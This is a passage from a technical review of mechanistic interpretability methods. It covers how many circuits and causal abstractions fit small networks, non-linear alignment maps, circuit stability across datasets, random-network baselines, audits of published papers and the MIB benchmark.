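The network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each and 45,543 in total. The paper's illustration of the same example shows only 25 and does not explain the difference.

The other strategy also failed to single out one explanation. One candidate algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accepts either case. Both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 alignments across the two. A researcher who had tried only one of them would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to try the other.

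### Why so many explanations fit

One cause is that an activation can take many values but a logic gate's output can take only two, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.3 the neuron computes OR, and with a cut-off of 0.7 it computes AND.

Some of the explanations also differ only in situations that never arise. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In several of them, a neuron receives one signal that means "not both inputs are 1" and another that means "neither input is 1". The second signal is never on without the first, so a gate that computes OR of the two signals gives the same result as a gate that copies the first. The 24 interpretations shrink to six if we count those that agree on every combination of signals the network produces as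 one. Patching one neuron at a time would create the missing combinations and could distinguish between some of these interpretations, but the circuit search used no such interventions.

The count of algorithms also includes near-duplicates. When the researchers tried all 56 formulas on that network, the four that aligned perfectly were all ways of writing "at least one, but not both". The circuit count is inflated because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately, and because a circuit only has to give the right answers. That requirement tests faithfulness, and some of the 85 circuits would probably fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to their IOI circuit.

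The headline numbers make the disagreement look larger than it is, but the disagreement is real because the two algorithms in the main example compute different intermediate values.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

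Training one network to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the researchers went from one gate to four, and showed no clear change after that. They had expected that a network computing more gates would use its neurons more efficiently, leaving less room for alternative explanations. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

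These results are hard to extrapolate to language models, which are vastly larger than these networks but also do vastly more. Boolean tasks are also unusually weak tests. Two binary inputs allow only four cases, 16 pairs of base and source, and 16 possible functions, so a neuron can easily match a plausible function by accident. By contrast, the wrong hypotheses about the network that adds three digits scored close to zero.

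The paper also includes a larger example, a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by several layers of three neurons. The researchers could search only the narrow final part, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the first part contains any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. This shows a large network can have many valid circuits, but the researchers built the narrow layers themselves, and the task still had only two answers.

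Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large language models, but they say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. That burden of proof seems fair, since researchers apply the same criteria to large models, where they cannot list the alternative explanations.

### A map that can match anything

The alignments in the XOR study assigned variables to groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also allows rotations of the activation space, and the general definition of causal abstraction sets no such limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

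- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

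These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised transformer almost certainly satisfies the second if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce almost any token in practice.

The network that adds three digits shows why the theorem holds. Take the hypothesis that the network computes *S = x + y*, and swap *S* from the source (4, 5, 9) into the base (1, 2, 3):

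1. A layer has infinitely many more possible activations than there are inputs. The map can therefore recode the activations so that every single coordinate identifies the entire input. It reserves one coordinate for *S*.
2. The swap replaces that coordinate. The result is a mixture that no ordinary run produces, in which one coordinate identifies the source and the rest identify the base.
3. The mixture identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's prediction, 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.
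4. The map now has to turn the mixture back into an activation. No ordinary input uses this mixture, so the map can send it to any spare activation that makes the network answer 12.

If the hypothesis were that the network computes *y + z*, the map would send the mixture to an activation that makes the network output 15. Both hypotheses would get an IIA of 1 on the same network, because the map would do the calculation that the test is meant to detect in the network.

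Such a map would need perfect information about the network and every activation in question. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem proves that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### What flexible maps do in practice

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They compared maps that use individual neurons with the rotations of standard DAS and with non-linear maps made from small reversible neural networks.

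The first experiment reused the hierarchical equality task, in which a network is given two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With rotations, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers well and the third layer badly, as in the original DAS study. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. A researcher using rotations would therefore conclude that the network stores the result for each pair in its early layers, but one using non-linear maps would find no such difference between layers.

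Even on untrained networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% by chance. But for the algorithm that carries the first object's identity forward, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small to use that information, since the activations do seem to contain it.

The results on indirect object identification (IOI) were more extreme. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening of the sentence. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, IIA was 100% for models of every size with random weights, even though only the two largest learn the task when trained.

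They also followed the largest model through training. The most complex map, with eight layers, scored almost perfectly from the start, before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Rotations came close to perfect only at the end, and their score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. As the model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough to find the algorithm in it.

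The theorem does not cover the random models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Their results are purely experimental, but in one way they are more worrying than the theorem, since gradient descent found the maps from ordinary data and the maps worked on held-out sentences. However, the maps failed a harder test, with low IIA on sentences whose names were all different from those used in the search.

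### Are linear maps the answer?

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A high IIA means nothing if researchers allow any map, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes in another way. Nobody has a principled rule for trading a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers who used probes never settled the same argument about how powerful a probe should be.

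The simplest reply is to keep the maps linear. How much linear maps would miss depends on how often networks encode variables non-linearly, and there is little evidence that language models do. Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its place in the sequence in the vector's size, and no rotation can separate the two. But Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say there is no known example of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly. The circle of weekdays is not an example, because it lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate.

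Linear maps are therefore a sensible default, though not a guarantee, and Sutter and colleagues suggest them where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. In later work on parasite features, they prove that a reversible linear map can create one if inputs that share the property do not vary too much along the direction that separates them from the rest. This condition does not seem rare. In one experiment, they controlled the sentiment a model expressed by patching whether the sentence was about food or entertainment.

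That paper also offers a check that does not rely on IIA. The researchers moved activations around the two-dimensional space their map had found and plotted the model's output at each point. For a genuine feature, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, ordinary inputs already lay in the region that produced the matching verb. For the parasite features, the inputs differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. Researchers can make this plot for any alignment with one or two dimensions to see whether the model's own activations ever express the property along the steering direction.

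### Explanations that predict new behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard also reply to the theorem, which they see as a stronger version of an old objection in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if "carrying out a computation" is defined loosely, it becomes trivial to claim that a physical system carries one out.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes interventions on the two match, however strange the map, because a researcher can use it to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. People usually want to go beyond the behaviour they have already observed and know what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, often on a task that nobody has fully defined.

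Their example is a child who sees two shapes and two faces and can say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the skill should carry over to arrows pointing up or down, provided the child can tell the directions apart. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was too general. They also cite work on language models in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict success on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. A contrived map should be much worse at predicting this, because it is unconnected to how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

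This is a good account of what an explanation is for, but if any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, a researcher cannot use an IIA of 1 on the original inputs to decide which algorithm to believe. Evidence for one algorithm over another has to come from new inputs, and so far such tests have worked well. Tests with new names exposed the flexible maps on the IOI task, and tests in new settings exposed the accidental alignments that Wu and colleagues had found in an untrained copy of Alpaca.

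A useful test changes something that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true but that an accidental map might depend on. Testing on new inputs of the same kind is not enough, since both the flexible maps and the parasite features passed on ordinary held-out data. Geiger and colleagues do not say which maps researchers should allow, but they expect the answer to vary with the kind of system and task.

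### The wrong cause on the right inputs

An explanation can be wrong even about the inputs on which it passes every test. Suppose a network has two inputs. A middle location copies the first input, and the output copies the middle location. The second input has no effect. A researcher tests the network only on (0, 0) and (1, 1) and proposes that the middle location copies the *second* input.

This explanation passes. It gives the right values for the middle location and the output on both inputs, and when the middle location is set to 1, both the explanation and the network give 1. But on the input (1, 0), the explanation predicts 0 and the network gives 1.

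No finite set of tests can rule this out, because for any explanation, someone could build a network that matches it on every tested input but not on the next one. The puzzle is about more than generalisation, though. The explanation already had the mechanism wrong on (1, 1), because the second input did not cause the output there either.

Another response is to restrict the explanation to cases where the two inputs are equal. Stating such conditions is good practice, because networks do learn shortcuts that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. The condition prevents wrong predictions, but the explanation is still wrong about the cause.

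Researchers can tell the explanations apart by varying the two inputs separately, as Wang and colleagues did with names and positions when they studied the S-inhibition heads. When researchers can write their own inputs, as they usually can with language models, this works better than a stricter definition of abstraction.

### Preferring simple maps, or keeping several explanations

Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the explanation with the simplest map is preferable, but say they cannot justify it formally. On the IOI task, the linear map's score followed the model's progress and the eight-layer map's did not, which suggests that the linear map was measuring something the model had learned. But they also found that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

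Researchers can check a map without a theory of simplicity by also testing it on an untrained copy of the model. If the map scores 100% on both the trained and untrained models, as the eight-layer map did, its score is not evidence of what the model learned. Control tasks for probes use the same logic, and Sutter and colleagues note that the CausalGym benchmark has already adapted them to causal abstraction. The check can rule out a map that is too powerful, but it cannot choose between two maps that both score much higher on the trained model than on the untrained one.

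Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuits for the XOR network still left more than one explanation. They also ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

A more relaxed position accepts several explanations if each predicts and controls the behaviour. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in terms of different quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

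How much this helps depends on what the explanation is for. If two explanations make the same predictions in every situation that matters, there may be no reason to choose between them. But someone who wants to edit the network has to choose a location for each variable, and two edits with the same effect on the tested task may have different side effects elsewhere. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a high-level and a low-level model agree under all the matching interventions, this doesn't show where the low-level model represents each variable. Constructive abstraction does require a location for each variable, but in the XOR networks several assignments worked equally well.

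### When are two explanations the same?

The number of explanations depends on which ones count as different. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, some of the XOR formulas would count as the same explanation. One uses the value "both inputs are 1" and another uses "not both", but any neuron that records the first also records the second with the labels reversed.

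Sun and Toneva use the idea to test whether two models work in the same way, even if nobody has yet described how either of them works:

1. Make variants of each model by changing components that lie outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact.
2. Compare the activations of one model with those of its own variant and with those of the other model. Record which of the two is closer, allowing for linear transformations.
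3. Repeat this many times, in both directions. If *p* is the share of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer, the score is *1 − |2p − 1|*.

If the two models use the same algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

To check the method, the researchers wrote six transformers by hand that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. The researchers compared 100 variants of each, and pairs that used the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

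Sun and Toneva then applied the method to the IOI task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 Small and Medium use one circuit, and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. The scores largely agreed with these findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain. If the method proves reliable, researchers could study a behaviour in a small model and check whether a larger one produces it in the same way.

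The problem that Méloux and colleagues found also affects this method. To make the variants, a researcher must already know which components lie outside the circuit. If a model has dozens of equally good circuits, as the XOR network did, a component that is irrelevant to one may be essential to another, so the score may depend on which circuit the researcher started from.

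## Do published papers meet the standards that both sides set?

Published papers often fall short of the standards that both sides set, but the evidence is limited to one small audit, tests on a few standard tasks and one well-documented disagreement.

### An audit of ten papers

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) asked whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Suppose a researcher patches an attention head and the model's answer changes. To conclude that the model normally uses that head for the task, the researcher has to assume, among other things, that the patch did not activate a pathway the model otherwise leaves unused. Economists call this an identification assumption and usually state it near the start of a paper. Lin and Liu complain that interpretability researchers report a good score instead, such as high faithfulness or a high IIA. Such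 a score measures what happened after an intervention but doesn't explain why that result supports the proposed mechanism.

They chose ten papers on circuit discovery, activation patching, causal abstraction, sparse autoencoders and probing. One person coded each paper on four questions:

- **Claim:** Does the abstract make a causal claim, and does it say what the claim rests on?
- **Assumptions:** Does the main text state them in a section of their own, discuss them in part, or leave them out?
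- **Falsifiability:** Does the paper include a test that could count against the claim, only a sensitivity analysis, or neither?
- **Substitution:** Does the paper treat a score as causal support without separately stating the assumptions?

None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six partly discussed them. None had a full falsifiability test, and three had a partial one. Five used a score in place of the assumptions, and three partly did so. The other two kept scores and assumptions separate. Both were mainly critiques of methods, and one was the illusion paper by Makelov and colleagues.

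The two circuit discovery papers were the IOI study and a 2023 paper by Conmy and colleagues on finding circuits automatically. The two causal abstraction papers were the Alpaca study and the paper that introduced DAS.

| | Conmy and colleagues | IOI study | Alpaca study | DAS paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim in abstract | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit | Explicit, basis not named |
| Assumptions in main text | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
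| Falsifiability test | None | None | None | Partial |
| Score in place of assumptions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Some of these marks look too harsh. The IOI and Alpaca papers both got the lowest mark for falsifiability, although the researchers tested assumptions behind their methods. The IOI researchers tested whether their circuit was complete, which Lin and Liu list among the assumptions of patching, and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. The Alpaca researchers ran their search on an untrained model, which tests the assumption that the search finds genuine alignments.

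Two people then independently coded thirty papers, seeing only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. Again they found no section on identification assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. An abstract can hardly reveal whether the main text has such a section, so the failure to find one adds very little to the result from the first ten papers, even though Lin and Liu treat it as their most robust finding. The coders also agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of the papers.

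In the larger set, all three causal abstraction papers substituted a score, compared with two of the seven activation patching papers. Lin and Liu suspect that published work on illusions has made patching researchers more careful. The audit covers too few papers to rank the two communities, and Lin and Liu say they chose the ten to support an argument, not to estimate how common the problem is. The audit does suggest that neither community routinely writes its assumptions down.

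### Circuits that change with the data

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much a circuit depends on the prompts and settings used to find it. It covers automated methods, which score every edge (a connection between components) and keep a small set of important ones.

The most exact way to score an edge is to patch it on every prompt. In GPT-2 Small, an edge's effect measured this way varied a great deal between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. Patching every edge is slow, so many researchers use edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output measure. With this estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

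They then looked at whole circuits, on three tasks and three models (GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). In the main test, they resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets and repeated the circuit search on each. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

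| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the original prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generate a new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges. New datasets gave more stable circuits than resampled datasets did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a new dataset is also a new sample.

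Settings mattered even more. In one experiment, the instruction-tuned Llama model had to complete a date with a later year, and the researchers used seven combinations of settings to search for a circuit. Six of the circuits had errors of 19–20%, but they ranged from 10 to 28 edges. The smallest and largest shared only three edges, an overlap index of 0.086. A researcher who tried only one combination would have had no sign that the others produced different circuits. On the IOI task the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they shouldn't have been trusted anyway.

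These results cover only edge attribution patching and its variants, and a circuit traced by hand might be more stable. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so a circuit's core edges could stay the same while its peripheral edges change. Méloux and colleagues still want researchers to report the overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and every average in the table is below that.

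### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a harder version of this problem. Correcting for the number of tests removes the salmon's result, but an effect in a neural network can be far above chance and still be no larger than it would be in a network with random weights.

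The paper therefore proposes running the same analysis on *B* randomised copies of the network. If *k* of them score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is

*p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)*

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies the test to three sets of linear probes:

- **Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT.** Probes on every layer easily beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.
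- **Parts of speech, in BERT.** Only the middle layers did significantly better.
- **Locations of places, in Pythia-160M.** The copies kept the trained embeddings and had random weights in the layers above. The embeddings alone predicted about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained network's final layers clearly did better.

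These results measure what BERT's trained layers add, so they do not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. A word like "awful" reveals a review's sentiment, and even a random network passes on much of the information in its input. A researcher who compares a probe only with guessing may therefore credit the network with structure that was already in the text.

All three experiments use probes, and academic researchers have had control tasks for probes since 2019. For circuits and causal abstraction, the paper relies on earlier studies, including the one in which non-linear maps scored 100% on random models.

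*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also discusses redundant mechanisms, where a circuit containing only one of them is still perfectly faithful. If components A and B both copy the input and the output is A OR B, a preference for small circuits can't choose between A and B either. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 reveals what the circuit with only B is missing, because the network outputs 1 and that circuit predicts 0. Interchange interventions make this kind of change, which favours the academic side's usual test. But the paper also criticises researchers for usually reporting IIA as a single number with no measure of uncertainty. It exempts exploratory work, so its criticism does not apply to the early stages of Nanda's process.

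In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues turned claims about circuits into hypothesis tests. Méloux and colleagues treat this work as the closest existing version of what they propose. But they point out that the tests evaluate a circuit that someone has already found, and don't show whether the same search would find it again with other data.

### Two explanations of one small network

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case in which two teams explained the same kind of network differently. The network had one hidden layer and learned to combine permutations of five objects, which are the 120 ways of reordering them. Given two permutations, it had to output the single permutation equivalent to applying one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) reuses this task and trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, so a network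 can get the other 8,640 right only by learning the rule.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network combines permutations by multiplying matrices. Each permutation *a* has a matrix ρ(*a*), chosen so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network computes ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*), then scores each possible answer *c* by the sum of the diagonal of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), which is largest for the right answer. The evidence came from the network's outputs, weights and activations, and from removing parts of it. Two patterns that the theory predicts explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and keeping only those patterns reduced the test loss by 70%.

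In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up and found what looked like a different algorithm. They first examined the activations closely, as a circuits researcher would, and then tested their account with interventions inspired by Geiger's work. They concluded that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that move the first object to fifth place.

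A neuron for that coset adds two numbers. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it moves the first object to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second permutation contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the object it moves to place 5 comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The sum is 0 if the first object ends up in place 5, and nonzero otherwise. For example, if the first permutation moves the object to place 2 and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. Twenty-five such checks, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any permutation.

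Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. Every network they examined had both of the properties that the teams described. But neither account fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the network carries out the multiplication step. The coset account allowed many different weights, including some that would make the network fail, and omitted the bias term, a fixed amount that the network adds to each output.

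Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, and that each neuron works with a pair of those vectors. This also explains a puzzling result in the first paper, that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The more common kind needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 100.

Lan and colleagues say methodological inconsistencies made the two original papers incomparable. This seems slightly wrong, because Stander and colleagues deliberately used the same task and architecture. The two teams noticed different properties of the same neurons, and each mistook a partial description for the whole algorithm.

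Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account cannot fit, and the results pointed in the same direction as before, so the interventions did not settle the matter. They conclude that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for one. This is awkward for academic researchers, who rely heavily on successful interventions.

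Their alternative was a *compact proof*. They used the explanation to build an idealised network, checked that network with little computation, and calculated how far the real one could differ from it. If the explanation is good, this guarantees a minimum accuracy in less time than trying every input. Across 100 networks, proofs based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For roughly half, they guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks, on inspection, did not fit the explanation.

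The coset account gave no guarantee for any network. This result is weaker evidence against the account than it seems, because turning an informal explanation into a proof requires choices, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues say that theirs may have been too pessimistic.

### Remedies and whose habits they would change

Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to include a section that lists its assumptions, gives evidence for each, and explains how the conclusions would change if one failed. Circuits researchers would have to defend the assumption that a patch doesn't activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused. Causal abstraction researchers already state an algorithm and an alignment map, but they would also have to defend the assumption that their search found a real alignment. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these sections could turn into boilerplate, so testing the assumptions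 matters more than listing them.

Academic researchers would have to change less to compare their results with random networks, since they already do this for probes and sometimes for DAS. Nanda also recommends random baselines in his guides, so circuits researchers would mostly need to follow advice their own community already gives. Both groups would have to change more to report stability. Researchers who find circuits automatically would have to show how much their circuits vary, and DAS researchers could no longer report only the best of three runs.

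Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes confidence bounds for scores such as IIA and patching effects. The simplest kind applies when a researcher fixes the number of interventions, *n*, beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average of a score between 0 and 1 lies within

*√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)*

of the measured one. For 1,000 interventions and 95% confidence the margin is about 0.043, so a measured IIA of 0.90 could really be 0.86.

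This bound fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, so Asiaee uses bounds that stay valid however often the researcher looks. The researcher can also concentrate on suspected failures, provided the calculation reweights the results. In the experiments, a version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions. Academic researchers would have to report IIA with a bound. Circuits researchers could still watch results as they arrive, but would have to widen the bounds when they pick the best of many components.

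The experiments also show that the bounds can support a circuit's score while giving little reason to prefer that circuit over others. Asiaee tested IOI circuits with between 3 and 13 heads, and restoring any one of these circuits recovered 96–97% of the lost logit difference. Establishing a recovery of at least 90% took 110 samples for the 3-head circuit and 102 for the 13-head circuit.

Test results also depend on the kind of intervention. A simplified version of an image classifier matched the original on 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says the method does not establish whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

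Lan and colleagues think guides like Nanda's teach people to do research but don't help anyone audit a finished study. They propose a public platform where researchers could post criticisms, replications and negative results at any time, and turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Software would trace each claim to its evidence and warn readers when an assumption turned out to be false.

Circuits researchers already do some of this on forums and Discord, where useful comments are easy to lose. Academic researchers depend more on peer review, which both permutation papers passed. They would have to keep reviewing work after publication. The platform would also need many active users, whom Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited.

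AI agents could do part of the replication. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a system of agents the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers but not the papers or their code, so the agents had to design their own experiments. Three human experts rated the work at 83% for experimental design and 92% for execution, well above Claude Code, a general coding agent. The overall rating on the safety papers was only 67%. These ratings measure how well the agents worked, not how many claims held up, so the study gives no replication rate for the field.

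Still, an independent experiment that reaches the same result is better evidence than a rerun of the original code. Easy replication would probably help most with exploratory circuits papers, because readers can't see how many analyses the researchers ran before the one they published. In causal abstraction, agents could also test rival algorithms that the original researchers never tried.

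## Where have the two sides converged, and where do they still differ?

The two communities now share a mathematical vocabulary, a benchmark and many colleagues, but they still disagree about when to state an algorithm and where to publish. Two of the leading circuits teams have turned from explaining whole networks to studying how interpretability can help with AI safety now.

### One vocabulary for many methods

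In the 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and ten colleagues restate most of the field's methods, from both communities, in terms of causal abstraction.

Causal abstraction researchers first had to widen the idea of an intervention. Their broader version, the *interventional*, turns a variable's existing mechanism into a new one instead of overriding it. This covers patching a single direction, where the network still computes the rest of the activation, and steering, where a researcher adds a vector to whatever the network computes.

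| Method | How the theory describes it |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | An interchange intervention |
| Path patching | A recursive interchange intervention |
| Circuit analysis and causal scrubbing | Kinds of ablation, described by a model in which two variables both affect a third |
| Sparse autoencoders and DAS | Translations of activations into a new set of variables |
| Steering | A change to the mechanism that computes an activation |

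Path patching shows how a translation works. In a *recursive* interchange intervention, the patched-in value comes from a run in which the researcher has already patched something else. Take a tiny network with input *x*. Component A outputs *x*, B outputs *2A*, the receiver R outputs *A + B*, and the network's answer is *R + A*. On the base input 1 the answer is 4, and on the source input 5 it is 20. Patching A in the ordinary way gives 20, because A affects the answer by every route. To isolate the direct route from A to R:

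1. Run the base input with A patched from the source, so A = 5. Patch B with its own base value, 2. R is now 5 + 2 = 7.
2. Run the base input again and patch only R, with the 7 from the previous step. A is back at 1, so the answer is 7 + 1 = 8.

So the direct route accounts for 4 of the 16 points by which patching A changes the answer. Wang and colleagues used the same method on attention heads in the IOI study.

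Restating path patching in terms of causal abstraction changes none of these numbers, and circuits researchers can use the method without doing so. But the restatement shows that they usually leave out an algorithm that predicts the specific output, such as the answer 8. A path-patching study measures how far the output moves, while a test of causal abstraction also needs that prediction. The restatement doesn't supply it. It also doesn't settle disagreements between methods, since different explanations still pass causal scrubbing and interchange intervention tests.

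The common vocabulary has had one clear practical benefit. It lets researchers score sparse autoencoders, single neurons and DAS on the same test.

### A benchmark with two tracks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which has one track for finding circuits and another for finding causal variables. Both use the IOI task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The causal variable track adds questions about cities. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. Competitors upload their circuits or alignments, and the organisers score them on hidden test data.

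The circuit track needs no proposed algorithm. If *m* is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

*f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))*

where ∅ is the network with every component replaced. Researchers had used faithfulness both to find components that help with a task and to find everything that affects it, so Mueller and colleagues split it into two scores. Each covers circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections up to all of them. One is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. The other is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best.

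A method's circuits might have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size because they leave out components that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers. These circuits would score an excellent 1.5 on the first measure but a poor 0.5 on the second. A researcher who wants to explain the model, including those components, should prefer the second measure.

On that measure, random circuits scored around 0.7. The best method overall, a refined version of edge attribution patching, scored between 0.00 and 0.22. Patching every edge exactly did not always beat the quick estimates. Exact patching scored 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, another small model.

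Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and measured how often each method ranked a true edge above a false one. Guessing would score about 0.5. Exact patching scored 0.28, and the best estimate scored 0.81. They suggest that exact patching did poorly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

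### How DAS and sparse autoencoders compared

In the causal variable track, competitors submit a map from an activation to new coordinates and specify which of those coordinates hold the variable. The map leaves the activation unchanged for single neurons, rotates it for DAS, and turns it into a large set of features for a sparse autoencoder. Submissions are scored by IIA.

These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent. Each entry gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

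| What the researchers patched | Position of the right answer in a list | Country of a city | Carrying a one in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (91) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best overall, and autoencoder features did no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues point out that DAS had an advantage because it alone uses the high-level model to build its features. The other methods used that model only to select among existing features. This explains why DAS beat the autoencoders, but not why autoencoder features did no better than neurons, since the researchers selected both in the same way.

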